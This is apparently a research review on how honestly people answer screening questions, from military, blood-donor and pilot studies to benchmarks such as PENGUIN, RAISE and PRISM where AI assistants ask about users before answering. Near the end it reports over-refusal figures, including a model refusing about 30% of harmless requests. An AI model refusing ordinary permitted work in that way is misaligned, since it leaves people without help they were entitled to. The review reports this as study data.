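The HopeBot study, which a team at University College London ran in March and April 2025, is the most detailed test of a language model giving a standard questionnaire. HopeBot runs on GPT-4o and asks the PHQ-9's nine questions in conversation. If a user answers vaguely, for example "maybe sometimes?", it offers the standard options. GPT-4o sorts each answer into one of the form's four categories, and ordinary software adds up the points.

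The 132 participants, 68 from the UK and 64 from China, filled in the PHQ-9 online by themselves, then talked to HopeBot in the same session for about 25 minutes, by typing or speaking. The conversation began with up to 20 turns of general talk to put them at ease and ended with a score and advice.

The two scores agreed closely. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot*, the first version of the paper, reports an agreement of 0.91, where 1 means that everyone got the same score twice. The journal version, *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), reports 0.92. The scores were identical for 59 participants (45%), and the median difference was one point.

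Close agreement still allows errors near a cut-off. About 95% of the paired scores differed by roughly four points or less, so someone who scored 8 on the form could score 11 with HopeBot and cross the usual threshold of 10. For 37 participants (28%), the second score fell into a different severity category. Among those who scored 10 or more on the form, agreement was 0.79, although this measure usually drops when a group's scores cover a narrower range.

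Participants' average scores differed by only 0.05 points between HopeBot and the form, so there is no sign that the conversation led them to admit more or less. The high agreement between the two doesn't show that the answers were true, because anyone who hid suicidal thoughts both times added to the agreement.

The design also made consistent answers likely, because everyone filled in the form first and many could presumably remember what they had ticked. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they had no clinical interview to check either score against.

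The participants were also unlike the users that a gate needs to catch. Nearly 90% had a degree, and about 70% had no more than mild symptoms according to the form. They had volunteered for a study of a depression chatbot, and nothing they wanted depended on their answers. The researchers excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled: 32 who left too much of the survey unfinished, 12 whose answers were incoherent or written by AI, and 15 who gave empty replies such as "good". Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of user experience, but an assistant can't exclude users who give one-word answers, and those users may be the ones who most want to get past the question.

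Participants liked the chatbot. Of the 75 who explained which score they trusted more, 53 chose HopeBot's, mostly because its explanations had made the questions clearer. Such explanations may help people who would otherwise misread an item. Some of those who preferred the form said the chatbot's prompts had made them overthink. The conversation also took about ten times as long as the written form, which people complete in two or three minutes, and someone who came for a fasting plan is unlikely to finish it.

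*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* mentions a system similar to HopeBot, SouLLMate, which gives a version of the PHQ without the question on suicidal thoughts and looks for suicide risk separately. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of chatbots and other AI systems. In one, 200 people answered ChatGPT-written versions of two questionnaires, and the agreement with the originals was 0.80 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety. This agreement is lower than HopeBot's, as one might expect when the model also changes the wording.

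In another study in the review, researchers offered a chatbot called Tabatha to 329 participants. Of these, 222 used it and 168, about half of those offered it, completed the PHQ-9. None of the 18 studies randomly assigned people to a person, a form or a chatbot to see which got more disclosures.

Recent experiments outside mental health don't fill this gap either. *MimiTalk* (2025) reports that interviews by an AI system produced candid views on sensitive topics. Its largest comparison was between 121 AI interviews and 1,271 human interviews from a media collection, with statistical matching used to make the two sets more alike. But people who talk to a journalist for publication have good reasons to be guarded, and matching can't remove those reasons. A fair test would randomly assign the same kind of participants to talk in private to either a human or an AI.

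*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) studied chatbots designed to draw out private details. For comparison, the researchers also gave people a form that invited them to share information about themselves and told them this was optional. Unlike a form, a chatbot can ask a follow-up question about what the user has just mentioned. But people's willingness to tell a chatbot their age or job doesn't show that those with an eating disorder would admit it when asked.

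### A disclosure that only ChatGPT received

People sometimes tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend (Chatterjee, 2026, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*). From her therapist's notes alone, she would have appeared to have no such thoughts.

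The case shows that a person can hide suicidal thoughts from a professional and still share them with a chatbot, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Users who also hide these thoughts from ChatGPT leave no conversation for a journalist to report on, so we can't count them from cases like this one. It is also unclear whether Rottenberg would have said yes to a screening question if she had come to ChatGPT for something else.

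In the HopeBot study, 48 of the 132 participants, more than a third, had already used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for emotional disclosure or other conversations about mental health. This is only a rough guide to how common it is to confide in a chatbot, because people who volunteer to test a depression chatbot are probably more open to it than others. The figure also doesn't show how many of them told the chatbot everything.

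### Who else can see the answer

Researchers can put people alone in a room and promise them privacy, as Lucas and colleagues did with the soldiers, but at home someone else may be looking at the screen. Gnambs and Kaspar cite experiments in which teenagers reported less drinking and marijuana use when their parents were present during the interview. In one experiment, parents' presence had this effect with paper questionnaires but not with computers, perhaps because answers on a computer seemed harder for others to see. Answers on a phone at home may not seem as well hidden.

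Voice makes this worse because everyone in the room can hear the assistant ask whether the user has ever had an eating disorder, and can hear a spoken answer too. About half of the HopeBot participants preferred text over speech, and many of them described text as more private. Nearly half also read HopeBot's replies on the screen instead of listening to the full recording.

A conversation with an assistant may also stay in the user's account, where someone else could read it. A patient who fills in a paper form hands it to a nurse and goes home without it, but a woman who tells an assistant that her partner hits her may still have the conversation on her phone that evening. A controlling partner may demand to read it. Even if she denies the violence, the partner can see that the assistant asked about it and may wonder what she had written before that. She might therefore avoid answering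 in a chat, even if she would have answered the same question at the doctor's.

A parent may also check a teenager's phone, an employer may be able to read conversations on a work account, and the company that runs the assistant may store them. Some HopeBot participants said they were uncomfortable giving sensitive information to an AI system, even in a university study with a strict ethics review. Users may be least likely to answer truthfully when a leak would harm them most.

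A developer could try to reassure users that they are only talking to a computer. Gratch and colleagues found that people felt safer when they believed this, even if a hidden operator was controlling the character. In an experiment, the researchers can explain the deception afterwards. For an assistant, the same reassurance would be misleading if employees, parents or anyone else could later read the conversation. An honest developer would have to tell users who can see their answers, and some would probably say no because of that.

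## What happens to honesty when an answer has consequences

A patient who tells a nurse about an eating disorder usually gets an offer of help. Patients may still hide a condition out of shame or fear of hospital, but those who want treatment have a reason to disclose it. In the fasting example, a user who tells an assistant about an eating disorder loses the plan they asked for. When an assistant uses a screening question to decide whether to give a response, users who want that response have a reason to deny the condition.

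Only vulnerable users have this reason to lie, so the incentive lowers the gate's sensitivity. It should barely affect specificity, because someone who has never had an eating disorder gets the plan by telling the truth. The incentive may also be strongest for the users at greatest risk, since someone with active anorexia may want the plan more than anybody else.

The closest evidence comes from studies of soldiers, blood donors and pilots. They could lose something because of their answers, and researchers had another way to find out the truth.

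### Soldiers with and without their names on the form

US soldiers returning from deployment must fill in a health form and review it with a clinician, and their answers go into their medical records. In a 2011 study, the Army doctor Christopher Warner and colleagues compared this form with an anonymous one in an infantry brigade about to leave Iraq. The routine form covered 3,502 soldiers. The researchers invited 2,500 of them to fill in the anonymous form as well, and 1,712 did. Both forms asked the same questions about low mood, loss of interest, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts.

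The figures below come from *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* in Psychiatric News and *Response bias, weighting adjustments, and design effects in the Army Study* by Kessler, Heeringa and colleagues (2013).

| Problem reported | Routine form | Anonymous form | Anonymous ÷ routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or post-traumatic stress | 4.2% | 12.1% | 2.9 |
| Depression | 1.9% | 7.0% | 3.7 |
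| Post-traumatic stress | 3.3% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| Fear of losing control or hurting someone | 3.4% | 8.6% | 2.5 |
| Conflict with a spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.6 |

Soldiers reported most of these problems two to four times as often when they were anonymous. The gap was smallest for family conflict, which is probably the least embarrassing item on the list. A fifth of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine form.

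The soldiers who volunteered for the anonymous form may have had more problems than the rest of the brigade, but that can't explain the whole gap. About 207 soldiers (12.1% of 1,712) reported depression or post-traumatic stress on the anonymous form, compared with about 147 (4.2% of 3,502) on the routine form. Even if every soldier who skipped the anonymous form was healthy, about 60 soldiers must have reported one of these conditions on the anonymous form but not on the routine one.

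The routine form was supposed to get soldiers into treatment, so answering yes led to an offer of help, as it would in a clinic. But soldiers worried about their careers and what their superiors would think. Many also believed that a positive result would delay their return home, although a former Army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that this was never official policy. Believing that an answer has consequences can be enough to change it, and an assistant's users may likewise imagine consequences that the developer never intended.

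*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) reports a British trial that tested the effect of identification alone. The researchers gave 611 military personnel in Iraq one of two questionnaires, alternating between them. One asked for a name, service number and address, and the other didn't. Everyone sealed their answers in an envelope, and the researchers promised both groups that commanders would not see the answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

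On the anonymous version, 4.8% of participants had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7% on the named version. For common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, the figures were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues find this contrast puzzling and suggest that soldiers may see post-traumatic stress as a clearer sign of weakness.

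I̶t may also be mostly noise.

The post-traumatic stress result is based on 15 people against 5, so adding a name may have cut reporting to a small fraction or hardly changed it. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect on reporting of common mental disorders.

Giving their names may affect people's answers less when they trust that those answers won't have consequences. Kessler and colleagues describe three large Army surveys in which soldiers were promised that their individual answers would never be shared with the Army, then asked separately whether they would identify themselves. Between 21% and 31% refused. The soldiers who gave their names reported slightly more mental disorders than those who stayed anonymous. Because the soldiers chose whether to identify themselves, this isn't a fair test of anonymity, but it shows that many people will report symptoms under their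 own names. Experiments on anonymity in other surveys have had mixed results, according to the same paper.

### The same people answering twice

Later studies compared two answers from the same person. In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), 789 members of the US National Guard completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts, knowing that one could lead to a referral to military mental health staff and the other could not. When their answers could not lead to a referral, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% when they could. Of the 9.4%, 61.5% denied having suicidal thoughts on the measure that could lead to a referral.

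That 61.5% overstates concealment, because many people switched in the other direction. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts when a referral could follow, 39% denied them when it couldn't. About 45 people reported suicidal thoughts only when no referral could follow, 18 only when one could, and 29 in both cases. Fear of a referral can't explain the 18, who may have understood the two measures differently or answered inconsistently. The same inconsistency probably accounts for some of the 45.

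*Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (2017) found that, among soldiers attending a health reassessment, 5.1% reported suicidal thoughts on an anonymous questionnaire, 3.0% on a questionnaire linked to their assessment, and 0.9% in the official reassessment. The rate fell as answers became more exposed to people who could act on them.

*Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 Australian officers' answers to their employer's questionnaire with their answers to identical questions from a university within six weeks. A high score on the employer's version could lead to an offer of counselling from a police psychologist. The officers, who had all agreed to answer twice, reported 76.3% as many symptoms to their employer as to the university.

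Officers with the fewest symptoms declared 84% of them to their employer, while those with the most declared 70%. Junior officers declared 65% and the most senior 82%, perhaps because senior officers had more secure jobs. Marshall and colleagues conclude that lowering the cut-off can't fix a screening test when the people with the worst symptoms hold back the most. By contrast, in the Dutch survey described earlier, where answers had no consequences, people with milder problems were less likely to have told anyone. The police study had only 90 participants, though, and all of them completed the employer's questionnaire first, which may have made them more aware of symptoms they then reported in the second.

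### Blood donors and the tests on their blood

In these military and police studies, answering yes could still bring help. Blood donation is closer to a gate, because a yes to certain questions means the person can't donate that day. Blood services turn away people who take drugs to prevent HIV infection (PrEP before possible exposure, PEP after it), because the drugs can delay the signs of infection that the services' tests look for. The drugs also show up in blood samples, so researchers can check whether people who passed the questionnaire were taking them.

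| Donors who passed the questionnaire | Drug found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-time male donors in Canadian cities | HIV prevention | 0 of 520 |
| First-time donors in England, 2023 | HIV prevention | 0 of 150 |
| Canadian men who tested positive for syphilis | HIV prevention | 3 of 110 (2.7%) |
| English men who tested positive for syphilis, 2023 | HIV prevention | 6 of 84 (7.1%) |
| Canadian men turned away earlier for taking these drugs | HIV prevention | 14 of 85 (16.5%) |
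| US donors who tested positive for HIV | HIV treatment | 46 of 299 (15.4%) |

The Canadian results come from *Nondisclosure of use of antiretroviral medications in Canadian blood donors* (2025), the English results from *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* (Debrah, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), and the American result from *HIV antiretroviral therapy and prevention use in US blood donors* (Custer, Quiner and colleagues, 2020). The 46 Americans on HIV treatment are the clearest case of nondisclosure, since people who take these drugs nearly always know they have HIV.

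The zeros don't show how many people taking the drugs lied, because the men who answered truthfully went home without donating and so aren't in the samples. If 10 men on PrEP come to donate and 5 lie, half of them have lied, but those 5 make up only 0.1% of 5,000 accepted donors. A developer who looked only at the users who passed a gate could also wrongly conclude that few people lie.

The tests also miss some false answers. England asks donors to wait three months after stopping PrEP, but the test used by Debrah and colleagues detects only PrEP taken in about the last five days. But a false answer isn't always a lie. An earlier English study, *Undeclared pre-exposure or post-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP/PEP) use among syphilis-positive blood donors*, notes that it is unclear whether donors notice the question about PrEP. Debrah and colleagues recommend better education and a short checklist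 before the appointment, which would help donors who don't know the rule.

Some donors may know the rule and think it doesn't make sense for them. The Canadian study points out that the message about risk to patients is hard to get across to men on PrEP, because the drugs lower their own risk of HIV. A user who considers themselves fully recovered from an eating disorder could feel the same way about a question they have to answer before getting a fasting plan.

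### Pilots and the medicines they declare

US pilots have to declare their medicines to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they apply for a medical certificate, and most can't fly without one. After a fatal crash, the agency tests the pilot's body for drugs. *Drug Use Reported by U.S. Pilots, 2009–2014* (DeJohn, Greenhaw and Lewis, 2020) compared the test results of 1,377 pilots with what they had declared.

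Of the 189 pilots with heart or blood pressure medicines in their bodies, 125 (66%) had declared them. Of the 115 with psychological medicines, only 5 (4%) had. Pilots used the same form to declare both kinds of medicine, but the consequences differed. Pilots with a treated heart condition can usually keep flying. Since 2010, pilots with mild to moderate depression have been able to get special permission to fly if they take one of four approved antidepressants, but those who have more serious depression or take another drug can be refused.

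An older FAA study, *Comparison of Pilot Medical History and Medications Found In Postmortem Specimens* (Canfield, Salazar and colleagues, 2006), found the same pattern. Of 223 dead pilots with psychotropic drugs in their bodies, 14 had declared a psychological condition and one had declared the drug. Of 149 pilots with heart medicines, 69 had declared a heart condition.

Some of these pilots may have started a medicine after their last application, and emergency workers may have given a few of them drugs after the crash. Neither seems likely to explain a gap between 66% and 4%. But mental illness also carries more stigma than high blood pressure, and pilots with heart conditions are probably older. DeJohn and colleagues found that older pilots were more likely to report truthfully. The comparison can't separate the effect of fearing the loss of a certificate from the effects of these differences.

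In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, 28% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their medical certificate. More than half said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers wouldn't suffer. These answers describe intentions, and nobody has checked them against what the pilots later declared.

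US service members face a similar choice before they deploy, because a mental health disorder can make them unfit to go. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, found 465 people sent to Afghanistan whose records contained a mental health diagnosis from the previous year. On the pre-deployment form, 224 of them (48%) reported having sought counselling or care for their mental health in that year. Few people forget such appointments within a year, though some may not have counted a visit about attention problems as mental health care. The true share of honest answers was probably somewhat higher, because the study included only people who deployed and so missed anyone who answered truthfully and had to stay behind.

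### Weight-loss medicines and age online

Online pharmacies that sell weight-loss injections are the closest comparison to the fasting gate. The customer fills in a questionnaire, and certain answers rule out a prescription. Someone with an eating disorder may have to hide it to get the medicine, and someone who doesn't weigh enough to qualify has to overstate their weight.

Nobody seems to have measured how often customers do this. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The dark side of the ‘miracle jab’* reports a lack of quantitative data on misuse by people with eating disorders. It cites an ITV News survey in which 78% of 14 eating disorder clinics had treated patients with anorexia or bulimia who had bought these medicines online. The survey shows that such patients can get the medicines, but not whether they lied or what share the questionnaires stopped. The same journal's *The big online pharmacy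 clampdown* describes Georgie Aldous, a man with an eating disorder who got the injections after filling in a questionnaire and later needed emergency care three times.

*Health? or Hype?* reports that the consumer group Which? went undercover in 2024 and was able to proceed with several pharmacies' online consultations after giving a false weight. Pharmacies have since begun to ask for photographs of the customer's body, although some remain laxer than others. The British pharmacy regulator now expects prescribers to check customers' information independently, according to Pharmacy Business' *GPhC to probe media report on online sale of weight management medicines*. A photograph can expose a false weight, but a person with bulimia may look healthy in it.

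Age is easier to study because almost every child knows the right answer. In 2022 Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, published a survey of children aged 8 to 17 with social media profiles. About a third had a profile that gave their age as 18 or over. Some had set up the account with a parent's help, and others had entered a false birth date years earlier to get past a minimum age of 13. A child who claims to be 13 at the age of 8 will be listed as 18 at the age of 13, so one false answer can give the child access to things meant for older users years later.

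Ofcom does not accept self-declaration as an effective age check in its guidance on keeping children away from pornography and other harmful material. OpenAI's extra protections for users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 have the same weakness if nothing else reveals the user's age, because a teenager who wants the adult version has a good reason to enter an earlier birth year.

### Trying again after a refusal

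A user who answers yes to a screening question and then gets a refusal probably knows which answer to change. They can ask again and say no, or ask a different assistant.

Some Canadian men honestly told a blood service that they were taking HIV-prevention drugs, and it turned them away. When they came back and passed the questionnaire, 14 of 85 still had the drugs in their blood. Most of those 14 had given several samples, and 10 tested positive more than once, so a single slip of memory is an unlikely explanation.

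We can't attribute the whole difference between the 16.5% and the zero among first-time donors to the refusal, because all the returning men had used these drugs before and probably very few of the first-time donors ever had. The other 71 returning men may well have stopped taking them, as the rule requires. Still, the result shows that some people change a truthful answer after it has led to a refusal, even when the organisation has the old answer on file.

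Honest first answers can quickly lose their benefit if users ask again and change them. Suppose 100 vulnerable users request a fasting plan, and 70 say yes when the assistant first asks about eating disorders. If half of those 70 ask again and say no, 35 of them get the plan, as do the 30 who said no at the start, for a total of 65. The 50% is invented, but a system that doesn't keep earlier answers can't prevent this. Users can also take the request to a competitor or a search engine, which might not ask them anything.

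### How many people tell the truth anyway

A defender of such questions could argue that most people are honest even when honesty works against them, and some of the evidence supports this. Two-thirds of the pilots on heart medicines declared them, the police officers reported about three-quarters of their symptoms to their employer, and nearly half the service members with a recent diagnosis admitted to seeking care. Screening that identifies half the vulnerable users still protects more people than no screening.

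Other reassuring numbers are less informative than they seem. In 2023, US investigators flagged about 4,800 pilots who received disability benefits as veterans but might not have declared the conditions behind them. According to NBAA (2023), the business aviation association, that was less than 1% of more than 600,000 certified pilots, and about 2,250 of the cases had already been resolved. AOPA's *FAA offers medical reconciliation process to some veterans* adds that only 60 of the pilots had conditions that might disqualify them. But most of the 600,000 presumably had no such benefits and nothing to hide. To measure how honest pilots are, we would have to divide instead by the number who had something to declare.

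In the studies that do use that number, honesty depends heavily on what people stand to lose. Pilots declared heart medicines far more often than psychological ones on the same form. The claim that most people are honest holds for the heart medicines but fails badly for the psychological ones.

The defender might add that a question can do some good even when the answer is false, because it makes the person stop and think. In *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders*, British military officers similarly saw screening as a way to get personnel talking about mental health. A 2006 article in Psychiatric News quotes a researcher who found that people who used online screening tools were more likely to seek care in person than people who didn't. But people who look for such a tool may already be thinking about getting help. If the first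 questionnaire in the police study made officers notice their symptoms, the order effect that may have distorted that study would also support this idea.

None of this shows that a user who lies to get a fasting plan will reconsider afterwards. But a single question takes the user only a few seconds to answer, so it could be worth asking even if the effect is small.

### What carries over to an assistant

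Losing a fasting plan matters much less than losing a pilot's licence. Many users will be only mildly curious and have little reason to lie, so an assistant should expect more honest answers from them than the FAA gets from pilots about antidepressants. But people also lie for small rewards. Some blood donors give false answers even though they gain nothing material from donating.

Users also face almost no penalty for lying to an assistant, which usually has no record to check their answers against. By contrast, a pilot who hides a condition can lose the right to fly if investigators find out, and a soldier's medical record may contradict what he writes on the form. Some donors probably answer honestly because a lie could put a patient at risk, but a user who lies about an eating disorder may feel that they are risking only their own health.

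Users have an incentive to hide the truth only if they realise what a yes will lead to. Someone seeing the question for the first time may answer truthfully before guessing its purpose, so the first answer could be the most informative. But the purpose is easy to guess when a question about eating disorders comes straight after a request for a five-day fast. A developer could hide the purpose better by asking at another time, but the first refusal would reveal it, and users might reasonably feel tricked.

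Among people who had something to declare and stood to lose by declaring it, the share who didn't declare it ranged from about a third for pilots' heart medicines in the 2020 study to more than 99% for psychological ones in the 2006 study. The rate for a fasting gate could fall almost anywhere in that range, so a developer who wants a usable figure will have to measure it with users who want the plan.

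## Tests of assistants that ask about the user before answering

Researchers have begun to build assistants that ask users about themselves before responding to a sensitive request. In tests, this information makes the responses considerably better. But in nearly all the tests, the answers to the assistant's questions come from a stored profile or a simulated user, so the assistant doesn't face people who have a reason to lie.

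### A benchmark with 14,000 scenarios

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test, using a benchmark called PENGUIN and a system called RAISE, which decides what to ask. PENGUIN has 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships, careers, education, social life and major life decisions. Each scenario pairs a request with a profile of up to ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotional state.

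Half of the scenarios come from Reddit posts. The researchers kept only the 0.4% of posts that revealed at least seven of the ten attributes, so their writers were unusually open about themselves. For the other half, GPT-4o wrote requests to fit invented profiles.

GPT-4o also graded the responses, always with access to the user's full profile. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on recognising risks, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances, and the safety score is the average of the three. In a check of 350 cases, its scores agreed closely with those of three human raters (correlation 0.92).

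Six models scored 2.79 on average when they received only the request, and 4.00 when they also received the user's profile. In one example, a student with depression and a history of self-harm asks whether the assistant believes in an afterlife. Without her profile, a model gave a detached philosophical answer that scored 1.67. With the profile, it acknowledged her pain and urged her to talk to someone she trusts, and its answer scored 4.00.

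Part of this gain is built into the scale, because a model can't tailor its response to a user it knows nothing about. In another example, a widowed engineer with gambling debts and severe depression asks how to find new hobbies. A response with ten ordinary tips scored 1.67. The tips ignore his situation but seem unlikely to hurt him. The response written with his profile scored 4.33, although it referred to him as "the user" instead of addressing him directly.

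### How RAISE chooses its questions

Few users would put up with ten personal questions, so RAISE looks for the few that improve the response most. If q is the request, U the set of attributes the assistant knows and B the maximum number of questions, the goal is to

maximise Safety(q, U), subject to |U| ≤ B

where Safety(q, U) is the expected safety score of a response based on those attributes.

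To see which attributes matter most, Wu and colleagues gave models one attribute at a time in 1,000 scenarios. With no attributes, the average score was 3.12.

| Attribute supplied | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.97 | 0.85 |
| Emotional state | 3.90 | 0.78 |
| History of self-harm | 3.83 | 0.71 |
| Marital status | 3.67 | 0.55 |
| Education | 3.53 | 0.41 |
| Physical health | 3.50 | 0.38 |
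| Economic status | 3.50 | 0.38 |
| Age | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Profession | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Gender | 3.33 | 0.21 |

The best questions also depend on the request. For each of 50 scenarios, the researchers tried all 120 sets of three attributes and picked the best one. This gave higher scores than always using the top three in the table. Some of that advantage must be luck, as with a PHQ-9 cut-off that researchers choose after seeing the data.

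Trying every combination is too slow during a conversation, so RAISE does the work in advance with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. For each request in its collection, the program repeats four steps:

1. It starts with no attributes and picks one to add.
2. It adds further attributes until it has five.
3. A model responds to the request using those five, and GPT-4o scores the response.
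4. The program credits that score to every choice it made along the way.

In the first two steps, the program has to balance attributes that have worked well against those it has hardly tried. It picks the attribute with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average safety score so far after choosing the attribute, P is a language model's estimate of how relevant the attribute is, N is the number of choices the program has made at this point, n is how often it chose this attribute, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the program gradually relies more on the scores it has seen. With the language model's estimates, the search needed 80 rounds to match what took more than 320 rounds without them.

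After 300 rounds, the program stores the best order of questions. When a new request arrives, RAISE finds similar requests in its collection and shows their question orders to the assistant's model as examples. The model then chooses what to ask. After each answer, a second module has the model rate how complete the user's background information is, from 0 to 5. The assistant responds if the rating is high enough and otherwise asks another question.

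Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler module that delayed answering only when a request looked vague. It asked 0.9 questions on average and barely improved the scores. It would probably answer a request for a five-day fasting plan without asking anything first, since the request isn't vague.

### What the questions gained

The table shows average safety scores without questions, with questions the model chose itself, and with the help of the stored question orders. The last column gives the number of questions in the full system.

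| Model | No questions | Model's own questions | With stored orders | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2.64 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 1.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.55 | 3.07 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.15 | 3.55 | 4.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.75 | 3.81 | 3.91 | 2.60 |
| QwQ 32B | 3.13 | 4.22 | 4.55 | 4.98 |
| Average | 2.86 | 3.56 | 3.77 | 2.7 |

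Wu and colleagues report an overall improvement of 31.6%. About three-quarters of it came from letting the model ask questions, and the elaborate search added only 0.21 points. GPT-4o also judged the responses during the search, so the stored orders may partly reflect which responses GPT-4o rates highly. All six models are now old, and four are small.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the first question. In a separate analysis of 50 profiles, the best first attribute raised the average score from 3.33 to 4.10, and the second and third together added 0.20. The search chose these attributes because they scored well, which somewhat exaggerates the gains. Still, this is encouraging for an assistant that can ask only one or two questions.

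### Where the answers came from

The published procedure for RAISE has no step in which anyone replies, although an illustration shows a user typing replies and Wu and colleagues write that the search uses "simulated user responses". When RAISE selects an attribute, it adds that attribute to the information it already has. The formal description allows no chance of a refusal or a false answer. The values evidently come from the stored profile, so the test assumes that every user is completely honest.

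The model receives a line stating that the user has a history of self-harm, so nobody has to word a question about it, decide whether an old episode counts, or interpret an answer like "not really". The test therefore leaves out most of what can go wrong with a screening question. The 31.6% estimates what questions could achieve if every answer were true and clear.

This matters most for the questions that RAISE finds most useful, which concern mental health, emotional state and self-harm. People often hide the truth about these subjects, whereas few adults would lie to an assistant about being married. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every attribute as equally hard to obtain. Suppose that knowing about past self-harm improves a response by 0.71 points for users with that history, and that half of them deny it. If the false answers did no harm, the average gain for these users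 would be about 0.36, less than the 0.55 in the table for marital status.

A false answer could also do more damage than an unanswered question. The module that decides when to respond rates how detailed the user's background is, but it can't check whether the background is true. If a user falsely denies a history of self-harm, the denial fills a gap in the profile just as a truthful answer would, and could lead the assistant to stop asking questions and respond.

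RAISE's users would have less reason to lie than users who face the fasting gate, because a truthful answer in PENGUIN usually leads to more sympathetic and specific advice, not the loss of something the user wanted. People might well be more honest as a result, but the test didn't measure this.

### Why true facts may not be enough

Users sometimes mention relevant facts without being asked. Kempermann and colleagues found that safety ratings fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the grader knew that a user was highly vulnerable. They then ran a second study to see how much it would help if users volunteered such facts. For each topic, they asked 100 regular chatbot users to rank 14 personal facts, such as income and debt, by how likely they were to mention each one in a request for advice. Ten professionals per topic ranked the same facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. The researchers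 then added the top one, three or five facts from each ranking to the requests.

With up to five facts, the average rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3, "somewhat unsafe", to almost 4, "moderately safe". That was still about a point lower than the same grader's rating when it had no information about the user. The grader was again OpenAI's o3, which had not been validated, so the size of the improvement is also uncertain.

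Using the users' ranking of facts instead of the professionals' made no clear difference. The two top-five lists were similar, sharing an average of 4.5 facts for health topics and 3.75 for money. However, the participants only said what they would disclose. Someone who would mention their income when asking about a loan might still leave out an eating disorder when asking about fasting.

The remaining gap could mean that five facts weren't enough, or that the models didn't use them well. The results of In and colleagues suggest that the second problem can be serious. They told 18 models about a user's medical condition or criminal record, then gave them requests that would be dangerous for that user. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of these requests.

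Refusal rates were lowest for risks to physical health, at 10.3%, compared with 16.7% for mental health and 42.7% for illegal or unethical activity. The low rate for physical health may reflect the type of request, since many of these requests were shopping tasks, such as buying alcohol for a pregnant user. The models refused 9.9% of all shopping tasks, compared with 43.1% of the dangerous questions.

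The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the dangerous requests, but also about 30% of the harmless ones. The researchers then had it list what it should avoid with such a user before responding. With this method, it refused 83.5% of the dangerous requests and only about 25% of the harmless ones. Across the 15 general-purpose models, the same method raised the refusal rate only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

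A gate can fail to protect users who answer honestly if the assistant doesn't act properly on their answers. The gate in the earlier example protected 57 in 100 vulnerable users when the assistant acted properly on 90% of honest answers. It would protect 40 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's initial rate of 63.8%, and 12 at the average rate of 18.6%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably much better at this step.

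### Getting an assistant to ask

A gate also fails if the assistant never asks its question. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, ask for missing information. Its benchmark has 5,181 scenarios, each with a photo, a request and a user profile that the model can't see. In a typical scenario, a user with a nut allergy sends a photo of baklava.

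The eight models, including GPT-5, responded without asking anything in 86% to 99% of cases. Models that reason at length before responding did no better. Without the profile, no model scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any subject, but all improved substantially when they received it.

Every hidden profile in these scenarios contains a risk, so responding directly looks worse than it usually is. Most people who send a photo of baklava have no nut allergy, and an assistant that asked all of them about allergies would soon become annoying. A fair test would include many harmless profiles and count unnecessary questions.

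Sun and colleagues also found that the mood of the image influenced the safety scores more than the mood of the text did, so a cheerful photo could make a model overlook a worrying message. Their remedy is PRISM, a small separate program that predicts from the photo and the request whether a safe response requires more context. On 1,080 test cases, its AUC was 0.978, meaning that it gave a higher risk score to a request that needed context than to one that didn't about 98% of the time. Vision-language models making the same prediction had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82.

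Sun and colleagues trained PRISM on examples they had produced in much the same way as the benchmark, so it may do worse with real requests. PRISM also addresses only the decision to ask, and they didn't test what happens when a user answers.

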